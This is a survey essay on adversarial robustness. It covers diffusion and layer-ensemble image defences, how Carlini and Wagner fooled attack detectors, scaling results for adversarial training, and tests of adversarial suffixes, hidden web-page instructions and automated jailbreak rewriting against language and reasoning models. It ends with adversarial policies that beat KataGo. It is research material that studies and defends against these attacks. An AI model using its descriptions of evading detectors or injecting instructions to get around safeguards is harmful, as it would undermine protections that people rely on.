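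In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), Chen, Dong and colleagues used a diffusion model first to shift each picture towards a more probable one and then to classify it. They reported a robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network at the time, and their tests included adaptive attacks. The first step comes close to correcting unnatural combinations, because it can remove a faint pattern that does not fit the rest of the picture. The method needs a lot of computation, since the model must process many noisy copies of each picture for each class.

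The many random draws could also mask the gradient, but a mathematical guarantee avoids this problem. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen et al., 2024) proved that its classifier's answers stayed correct for more than 70% of CIFAR-10 test images under any L2 perturbation smaller than 0.5. That limit is small, but the result does not depend on the attacker's skill.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones on five benchmarks where some naturally occurring cues stop predicting the label. A generative model cannot rely on one predictive cue, because it has to account for the whole picture. The results support the idea that generative models use more of the evidence, but they don't show that this makes the models hard to fool deliberately, because the benchmarks did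 not include an attacker.

### Agreement between layers

Different layers of a single classifier can also support different labels for the same picture. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a classifier on each of several layers of one network. When an attack fooled the whole network, the classifiers on the middle layers often still favoured the correct class. This fits Armstrong's guess that the network's internal state can conflict with a false label.

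They turned this observation into a defence that gives the network the picture at several resolutions at once, with random noise and small shifts, and combines the predictions of its layers. Their method for combining them, CrossMax, first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate. It then ranks each class's scores across the layers and uses one from the middle or near the top instead of the highest. A plain average would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the others, whereas with CrossMax an attacker should have to fool several layers together.

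Without adversarial training, the system reached an accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The perturbations from attacks on it also looked like the target class, which suggested that an attacker now had to change features that people can see.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions had hidden useful gradients. Standard adaptive techniques reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The layers had disagreed because earlier attacks had not properly targeted them all. Since the layers process the same picture and each builds on the ones before it, it is unsurprising that one perturbation could mislead enough of them.

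### Why detecting an attack is hard

Carlini and Wagner had seen the same pattern in 2017, when they defeated ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Some were extra networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, while others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal values. The detectors had worked against existing attacks, but they relied on properties that adversarial examples need not have.

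To defeat a detector with its own network, they treated the classifier and the detector as one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's output, positive when it suspects an attack, the extra class gets the score

(D + 1) × the highest ordinary logit.

Suppose the highest logit is 8. If D is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 12 and the classifier chooses it. If the attacker lowers D to −0.5, "adversarial" scores 4 and the classifier chooses the label with the logit of 8 instead. An ordinary attack that searches for the label "airliner" on this combined classifier will therefore fool both networks. The most resistant of the ten detectors randomly switched off neurons and measured how much the network's answer varied. It forced the attacker to use larger perturbations but did not prevent the attack.

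Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to notice that something is wrong with a picture than to say what the picture shows. Suppose a classifier may reject inputs, and for 90% of natural pictures it accepts the picture with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. Then there is a classifier that never rejects and has a robust accuracy of at least 90% within ε/2.

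The construction takes any input x′, searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the original system accepts, and outputs that picture's label. If x′ is a natural picture x altered by at most ε/2, the search can always find x itself. Any other picture it finds first is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x. The original system accepted that picture, so its label must be correct.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust within ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every picture within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves a picture by up to ε, the midpoint between the original and the altered picture lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is close to the original, so if the detector accepts the altered picture, that picture must have the correct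 label too.

Both constructions ignore how much computation the search takes. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could take only two settings, there would be 2³⁰⁷² images to check. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task on which every robust classifier is too slow to use. Consistency checks might have an advantage on such a task, but the proof gives no reason to expect one.

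Tramèr used the result to test whether claims about detectors were plausible. For 11 of 13 published detectors, the reported performance implied that one could build a classifier, though perhaps a slow one, far more robust than any that existed. Either those detectors exploited the gap in computation or, more likely given the record of such defences, their designers tested them against attacks that were too weak.

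## Whether larger and more accurate image classifiers resist better

Armstrong expected algorithms to get better at avoiding adversarial examples as they get smarter. A smarter image classifier could be one that makes fewer errors on ordinary pictures, has more parameters (the weights that training adjusts), has learned from more or more varied pictures, or has been trained against attacks. Accuracy, size and data usually grow together. Training against attacks is a separate choice that takes extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it matters far more for accuracy under attack than the other three.

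### Higher accuracy from ordinary training

Ordinary classifiers have become much more accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the best published results for each year. The best clean accuracy rose from 80.6% in 2018 to 91.0% in 2022 on ImageNet, and from 93.6% in 2018 to 99.5% in 2020 on CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy did not rise with clean accuracy. RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, includes one ordinary network for comparison, a WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it has a clean accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. This budget is large. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of 0.004, about an eighth as much, to make Inception-v3 give photographs some wrong label. Ordinary networks could therefore differ slightly in robustness and still all score zero, but those differences would not matter to an attacker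 with a budget of 8/255.

Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness even among defended networks. In the late-2020 ranking, one defended network had a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of 0.3%, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks scored 87.1% and 44.0%. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern outside the usual benchmarks. Its most accurate networks, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with ordinary training, had no robustness to attacks.

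Salvatore and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP, which learned from a huge collection of pictures and captions instead of a fixed list of classes. At CLIP's normal resolution, the images it matched strongly to a piece of text varied substantially in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one kind of scene. The figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was more than 130,000, so CLIP's broader training had not noticeably reduced the number of directions. As with their CIFAR-10 results, these figures partly reflect the random noise from which the search started.

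Gilmer and colleagues' sphere experiment helps explain why lower error rates give so little protection. By their approximation, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.001% could raise the largest possible average distance to the nearest error only from about 0.10 to about 0.19. A random test would find a thousandth as many errors, but an attacker would have to move less than twice as far. This bound does not hold for photographs, but photograph classifiers can also make errors that are very rare and still close to most pictures.

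### Pictures that nobody optimised

Scale does help with strange pictures that weren't computed to fool the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks did not use the classifiers' gradients. They used random changes, overlaid coloured geometric masks, manipulations with added objects, common kinds of image damage, and artistic renderings of the classes. For each classifier, they measured how many of the pictures it had originally classified correctly were misclassified under attack.

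This failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. According to the fitted formula for data, a classifier trained on 1.2 million images would fail on about 36% of pictures, and one trained on 22 billion, about 18,000 times as many, would fail on about 23%. The two effects overlap because classifiers trained on more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59).

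The kind of data mattered as well. The largest version of DINOv2 did best, failing on 10.3% of pictures after training on a carefully selected collection. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images, taken from the web, did almost as well. Most CLIP models did worse than expected from the amount of their training data.

For classifiers with ordinary training, these results are the best evidence for Armstrong's expectation. A fox behind a pattern of coloured shapes is a visibly unnatural combination, and more capable classifiers recognise the fox more often. But the test is little evidence of how well they resist an attacker who searches for the one change that works on a particular picture.

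Larger classifiers also rely more on shape. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people chose an object's shape over its texture about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50 did so 22% of the time. A version of ViT-22B, a vision transformer with about 22 billion parameters, reached 87%. Size may not explain the whole difference, because these networks also differ in architecture, data and training method.

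Relying on shape should make a classifier's errors look more reasonable to people, but it does not stop a calculated attack. If the network detects shapes through fine details, as Crawford and colleagues argued about ears, an attacker could fake the outline of a wing without drawing anything a person would see as a wing.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training changes the quantity that training tries to make small. In place of the average loss on natural pictures, it uses the average loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

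minimise over θ the average of [maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of pictures, the engineers hold the weights θ fixed and use projected gradient descent to find a damaging perturbation for every picture. They then hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps of 2/255 each and limited the total perturbation to 8/255. They estimate that each round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

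Adversarial training supplies some of the combinations that natural pictures lack. Ordinary training never raised k, the penalty on fur and a fuselage occurring together, because no picture contained both. If an attack on a pig activates the fuselage detector while the fur detector is still active, the network trains on that combination, labelled "pig", and the gradient pushes k upwards. Adversarial training can also reduce the weight of detectors that are easy to fool, as it did in Ilyas and colleagues' model.

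Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. To see how large the difference can be, suppose that every picture has 10,000 values, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 5. A simple learner reverses the signs of its training pictures from the −1 class, averages them with those from the +1 class, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

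With one training picture, the weights are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 values, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 picks the sign of every change to match the weights, so the noise adds up instead of cancelling, and robust accuracy is close to 0%. It rises to about 30% with four training pictures and about 99% with nine. Because clean accuracy is nearly perfect even with one picture, ordinary tests would not show that the learner needs more data.

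Real networks also resist better when they are trained on more images. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which was trained with extra images, had a robust accuracy of 65.9%. The same researchers trained the same architecture without extra images, and it reached 57.1%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers have since used generative models to produce millions more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images and measured a robust accuracy of 71.7%, above the previous record, and a clean accuracy of 93.3%.

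Training a classifier on extra tasks can partly replace training it on more pictures. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added tasks whose labels a computer can produce, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached a robust accuracy of 56.2% on CIFAR-10. On a set of chest X-rays, where more data is hard to obtain, robust performance rose from 50% to 83%, on a scale where random guessing scores 50%.

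Their measurements also support the earlier point about conflicting gradients. Among their adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy correlated at −0.87 with the cosine between the tasks' gradients, so networks whose tasks needed more similar changes to the picture tended to be easier to fool.

### The best results so far

By July 2026, Bunzel had counted 186 adversarially trained entries in RobustBench's four rankings, which cover different datasets and perturbation budgets. The newest entry was from 2024. The table compares the leaders with earlier results, all measured with AutoAttack under the L∞ norm. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for the other two datasets, so the percentages are not comparable between datasets.

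| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader in July 2026 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
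| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader in July 2026 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Among networks trained against attacks, clean and robust accuracy can rise together. On CIFAR-10, the leader is 6.5 points more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network on unaltered pictures and 31 points more accurate under attack. On ImageNet, the current leader's robust accuracy is more than 14 points above the 47.6% reported in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022).

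The model that now leads on CIFAR-10 has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with a filter on its internal features added after training, so the latest gain did not come from a larger network.

The ImageNet ranking provides little evidence of what more data could do, because 29 of its 30 networks used only the standard training set. Researchers who adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images, reported a robust accuracy 11.4 points above the previous ImageNet record. Their result suggests that data still limits robustness on large photographs.

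Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture to measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The average drop was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because every comparison there used the same architecture, whereas many of the CIFAR comparisons used a similar one.

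The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time, but it remains. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, but the best ordinary network was still more than 13 points ahead. An engineer who expects few attacks may therefore reasonably choose an ordinary network, even though it is easier to fool.

### How far more computing power could go

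Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness changes with the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained eight sizes of network, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures from generators of different quality. They then fitted the results with formulas, the simplest of which has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E does not, so the loss cannot fall below E however large the classifier or its training set. The quality of the generated pictures changes both B and E.

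According to the formulas, earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data they used. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more pictures, using the same computing power as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.6%, about a percentage point higher. Adding parameters therefore helps only if the amount of data grows enough too. With good generated pictures, the best use of ten times the computing power is a network about 3.6 times as large and about 2.7 times as many pictures. With the worst pictures they tested, extra data is worth less, and the best use is a network about 5.4 times as large and about 1.9 times as many pictures.

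Their largest run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and produced the network in the table, which has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The fitted curves rise slowly from there and level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Matching their estimate for people, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. With a realistic amount of computing, progress would have to come from better training methods and architectures.

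The ceiling is an extrapolation from networks that all scored well below it, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. A more complicated formula gave a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the researchers studied only one family of architectures on one dataset of small images. In 2023, Ghamizi and colleagues wrote prematurely that adversarial training with augmented data had reached a plateau, when the best CIFAR-10 networks they cited scored about 66%. The slow growth is better supported than the ceiling, because the formulas correctly predicted which training settings would beat the earlier record.

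### Pictures that no longer show their label

Some of the remaining error may come from perturbations that change what the picture shows. Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget does this. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network would have misclassified about 630 of these without any attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and later the clean ones, rating their confidence in each label as high or low.

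People's average accuracy on the attacked pictures was about 64%, 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test would be 90.5%, very close to the ceiling the formulas predict.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of four participants (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object of the original class.

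The correct answer for these pictures has become doubtful. A network that gives the same answer as most people still counts as wrong, because the benchmark keeps the original label. Armstrong limited his claim about smarter systems to questions with a clear answer, but an attack can make even "Is this a horse?" unclear. An attacker who has to change the horse until people too would call it a deer has lost much of the advantage of an invisible perturbation.

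Invalid pictures explain only part of the shortfall. The network also misclassified the other 1,902 pictures, which still showed their original class well enough to pass the rule. Without the invalid pictures, its robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. Some of the improvement for people is automatic, because the rule removes pictures they got wrong.

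The match between the two 90% figures could also be a coincidence. One is an extrapolated limit for networks that attackers target directly, while the other comes from three researchers looking at tiny pictures altered to fool a network. Still, the study shows convincingly that perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target for this test.

Salvatore and colleagues repeated their test with random noise on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones generally accepted less varied images. The images varied substantially in about 250 directions for the most robust networks, compared with about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for natural photographs. Some of the images that began as noise became recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a network with a robust accuracy of 71.1%, but they all still looked like noise for a network at 43.2%.

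Robust networks therefore need more of the features that people see to assign a label with confidence, which is close to what Armstrong hoped for. But this came from training on attacks, and most of the images they labelled confidently were still unrecognisable.

### Vision-language models

GPT-4 also labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. It got 44.1% right, compared with 64% for people, even though it was a far more general system than any CIFAR-10 classifier and the pictures had not been altered to fool it. However, CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and without GPT-4's accuracy on the clean versions, it is hard to tell how many of its errors came from the perturbations.

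The attack used another network's gradients, so the result does not measure GPT-4's robust accuracy. An attacker with a vision-language model's own gradients could do much more. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that adversarial images can control generative models at runtime. They also cite researchers who question whether such large models can be made robust at a practical cost. Adversarial training multiplies the cost of training, which is already very high for these models.

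The leading vision-language models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4, so its score is a poor estimate of theirs. Their owners usually keep the weights private, so outside tests may overestimate their robustness. Attacks that use written labels misled many models without any computation, which also suggests that general ability does not remove the problem.

### Comparing classifiers with people

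Human performance is the usual evidence that robust vision is possible. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, six people sorted photographs covered with coloured geometric masks into ten classes. Their accuracy stayed above 93% even when the masks were half opaque, while the accuracy of most networks tested often fell sharply under the faintest masks. But people can also make errors on adversarial examples.

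Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that adversarial pictures computed against ordinary networks could also fool people who saw them only briefly. Bartoldson and colleagues note that people who had longer to look were not fooled. A glimpse may leave too little time to compare the parts of an object and correct a first impression, a kind of check that ordinary classifiers lack.

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for a weaker effect in 2023. They asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like a given class, such as a cat, even when neither picture showed one. People chose the picture altered towards that class more often than they would by chance. So some of the patterns that networks use also affect human perception.

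This kind of bias is very different from the error in the pig example. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that people choose the altered picture 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That would happen if the perturbation swayed one choice in ten and people guessed on the rest. With enough trials, researchers can be very sure that the bias exists, but an attacker could not rely on it to change any one person's answer. Choosing the more cat-like of two vases also doesn't mean that someone believes it is a cat. Inception-v3, by contrast, would label the altered pig "airliner" every time.

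According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small L2 perturbations of large photographs could fool people, and that this worked better if the attacked network had been made robust. People may fail to identify such pictures correctly even with extra time. The better a network's features match human ones, the more an attack on the network has to change what people see.

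None of these experiments attacked people the way researchers attack a network, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement with respect to each pixel. The perturbations were made to fool networks and then transferred to people. People may therefore misclassify nearby images that no one can search for, and their robust accuracy against a white-box attacker is unknown. Their good performance shows that transferred attacks usually fail against human vision, which is not true of most classifiers.

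### Other budgets and other attacks

Adversarial training directly protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training. For example, training within an L∞ limit never includes pictures in which a single black pixel has turned white, so it doesn't directly teach the network to classify them correctly, even though that change is small under the L2 norm.

A network that scores well under one norm can do much worse under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from the L∞ ranking and found an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points.

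The problem extends to changes that people can see. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet pictures, half of them covered with faint geometric masks. The networks learned to cope with masks of different shapes, but not with masks in new colours. They had learned to ignore a particular kind of interference, whereas a person would recognise a mask of any colour as something in front of the object.

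Better architecture can reduce this weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared modern networks and found that small changes had a large effect. The most important change replaced the first step, which cuts the picture into separate patches, with a few convolutional layers, which scan it in small overlapping windows. This made the networks more robust to the L∞ attacks they had trained against and improved their robustness to other kinds of attack even more.

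Size may help in the same way when engineers train a network against attacks. In the robot-learning study, larger networks were more accurate under adversarial training, and the most robust network of each type was the largest, trained with an improved version of the method. A larger network can presumably keep more of the detectors it needs for ordinary pictures while also learning to resist the attack. However, engineers have to choose the training attacks in advance, and an attacker can use a different one.

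## Whether stronger language models and game-playing systems resist better

Outside image recognition, researchers can test Armstrong's claim about smarter systems on language models and game-playing programs. They can make a language model more capable by making it larger or letting it reason for longer, and the best Go programs already play far better than any person.

### Larger language models

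In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested how size affects robustness in two families of models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The team turned each model into a classifier by training it on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, or deciding whether the first word of a text was longer than the second.

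All three attacks added a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. One chose the tokens at random, another used the model's gradients, and the third searched without gradients. An ordinary film review, for example, might be followed by a string that no reviewer would write and that a person would ignore. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

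Larger size alone did not reliably make language models harder to fool. On film reviews, the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly, so accuracy on unaltered text was a poor predictor of resistance to attack.

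Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 new examples and added them to a growing pool, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

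Larger models' defences also generalized better when the attacker moved the added string. After training on strings at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their resistance when the strings were placed 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning, so even the larger models' defence still depended on where the strings had appeared in training.

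Howe and colleagues then asked how fast an attacker's costs rise as the defender spends more on training. On the spam task, the computing power needed for a 2% success rate grew roughly as

attack cost = constant × (training cost)^s, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much adversarial training would force the attacker to use only ten times as much compute. For every model size Howe and colleagues studied, an attacker could therefore keep up while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. But larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this continues, but this extrapolates well beyond their largest model.

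The exponent describes how the attacker's and defender's computing power grow, not which is larger. In one comparison on spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the computing power of the model's original training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. That took about as much computing power as running the attack on ten emails. A defender does this training once, whereas these attackers had to compute a new string for each text, so the defender may be better off than the exponent suggests.

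*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that larger models cost more to attack without becoming correspondingly more robust.

### More time to reason

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and its users or developers can let it spend more computing power on those steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the extra computing power made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks they used.

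In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. More attempts or longer hostile text made the attack more likely to succeed. But when the researchers held the attacker's effort fixed and let the model reason more, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to work out what the attacker wants.

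One transcript shows the kind of check Armstrong had in mind. The model noticed that the examples in the hostile section all ended in the same answer and considered giving it too. It then reasoned that they were in the part it had to ignore, and worked out the real answer. An ordinary image classifier has no step in which it checks its first answer.

More reasoning also helped when the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model was using to answer a question, and in most settings the attack's success rate fell to zero. A version of o1 that accepts images became more accurate as it reasoned longer on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. It also improved on the unaltered photographs, so some of the gain came from better recognition in general. Nobody had computed these perturbations against o1, so the test shows only resistance to transferred attacks.

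Zaremba and colleagues also let attackers directly change some of the numbers the model uses to represent text, which ordinary users cannot do. Longer reasoning still helped the model resist on almost every task, but attackers who could change enough of these numbers without limit succeeded nearly every time.

Reasoning helped least when it was unclear what counted as a correct response. In one test, another language model rewrote harmful requests, learned from its failures, and succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the task, because the rewritten request often had no obvious harmful purpose, and an answer could contain general information that the policy allowed but the grader counted as a violation. Human evaluators often disagreed about such cases.

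This closely matches Armstrong's condition that the question must be clear. "What is 66 times 53?" has one answer, and further reasoning can recover it from a misleading prompt. If a policy doesn't settle whether an answer is acceptable, a model can reason for longer without getting closer to a correct label. Zaremba and colleagues make a related distinction between writing a law and applying it. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a policy better, but it cannot close a loophole in the policy.

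People also tried to make o1-preview break real content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences mean little, but the overall increase suggests that reasoning can help even with imperfect policies. Still, roughly doubling the number of attempts needed is a much weaker result than a success rate near zero.

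Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes get a model, especially o1-mini, to reason less. They also found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model used the most computing power than on typical cases, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

Follow-up work points to two further limits. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, obtained similar benefits with smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker had access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the training data. On this account, a model might reason its way through an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts, but it would have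 little reliable information to reason from if a perturbation made the parts themselves unfamiliar. In its experiments, models that were already robust benefited most, and less robust ones began to benefit when the attacker had a smaller budget.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman Go program

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that people working on AI safety have often expected robustness to come naturally as systems become more capable. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game is a favourable place to test this expectation because its rules clearly determine who has won, and programs train by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

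Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use the outputs of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but not the network's weights or gradients. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

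The researchers' first adversary exploited a quirk in how KataGo decided to pass. After they fixed this, a new adversary exploited a more serious weakness. This adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the stones, and sometimes until the move before.

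KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. More search helped it against this adversary, but it still lost most games. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play better than the best people, it lost 97.3%. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

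Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and it beat KataGo even though amateurs could easily beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

These positions are legal but unusual, because ordinary opponents hardly ever steer a game into them. Their features can occur together, unlike fur and a fuselage. KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses local patterns to estimate whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails for large rings. If so, each part of the ring looks normal, and the error lies in how the network combines the parts.

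Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The values differed clearly in a few parts of one layer, and training on ring positions changed the same parts. These findings help locate the weakness but do not establish how it arises.

Armstrong expected smarter systems to compute more of the relevant features, but KataGo lacked a useful one that amateur players learn easily. A program can become superhuman without learning a feature that its usual opponents never exploit. Skill may still give some protection, since the adversary had to find an unusual strategy and won less often when KataGo searched longer. But the experiments show that very high average skill is not enough to prevent such attacks, even when the question is clear.

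### Three defences for Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its training games from ring positions. The second was to run nine rounds of training in which an adversary and KataGo took turns adapting to each other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

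They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often the new adversaries won.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
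| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training against adversaries made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Most of the defended programs did better than the original KataGo, which lost 72% of its games even when it searched 10 million positions. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round defence when the defence searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so beating longer searches required a different adversary. Small differences between the rows mean little because the rows come from different adversaries.

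The new adversaries mostly used variations of the same ring strategy, changing the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it. People can defend against all of these versions in much the same way. The nine-round program had learned to beat almost every earlier version, but what it had learned did not carry over to the next one. The adversary that achieved the 81% result was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

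Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating positions prevented the expected recapture. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but fewer when KataGo searched longer.

The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program mainly against itself makes it less likely to explore the positions these attacks exploit. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, but in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

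Several of the same researchers worked on both the Go experiments and Howe and colleagues' study, so the two are not fully independent evidence. But others, including KataGo's developer, have reproduced the ring attack.

### Successive language models in 2026

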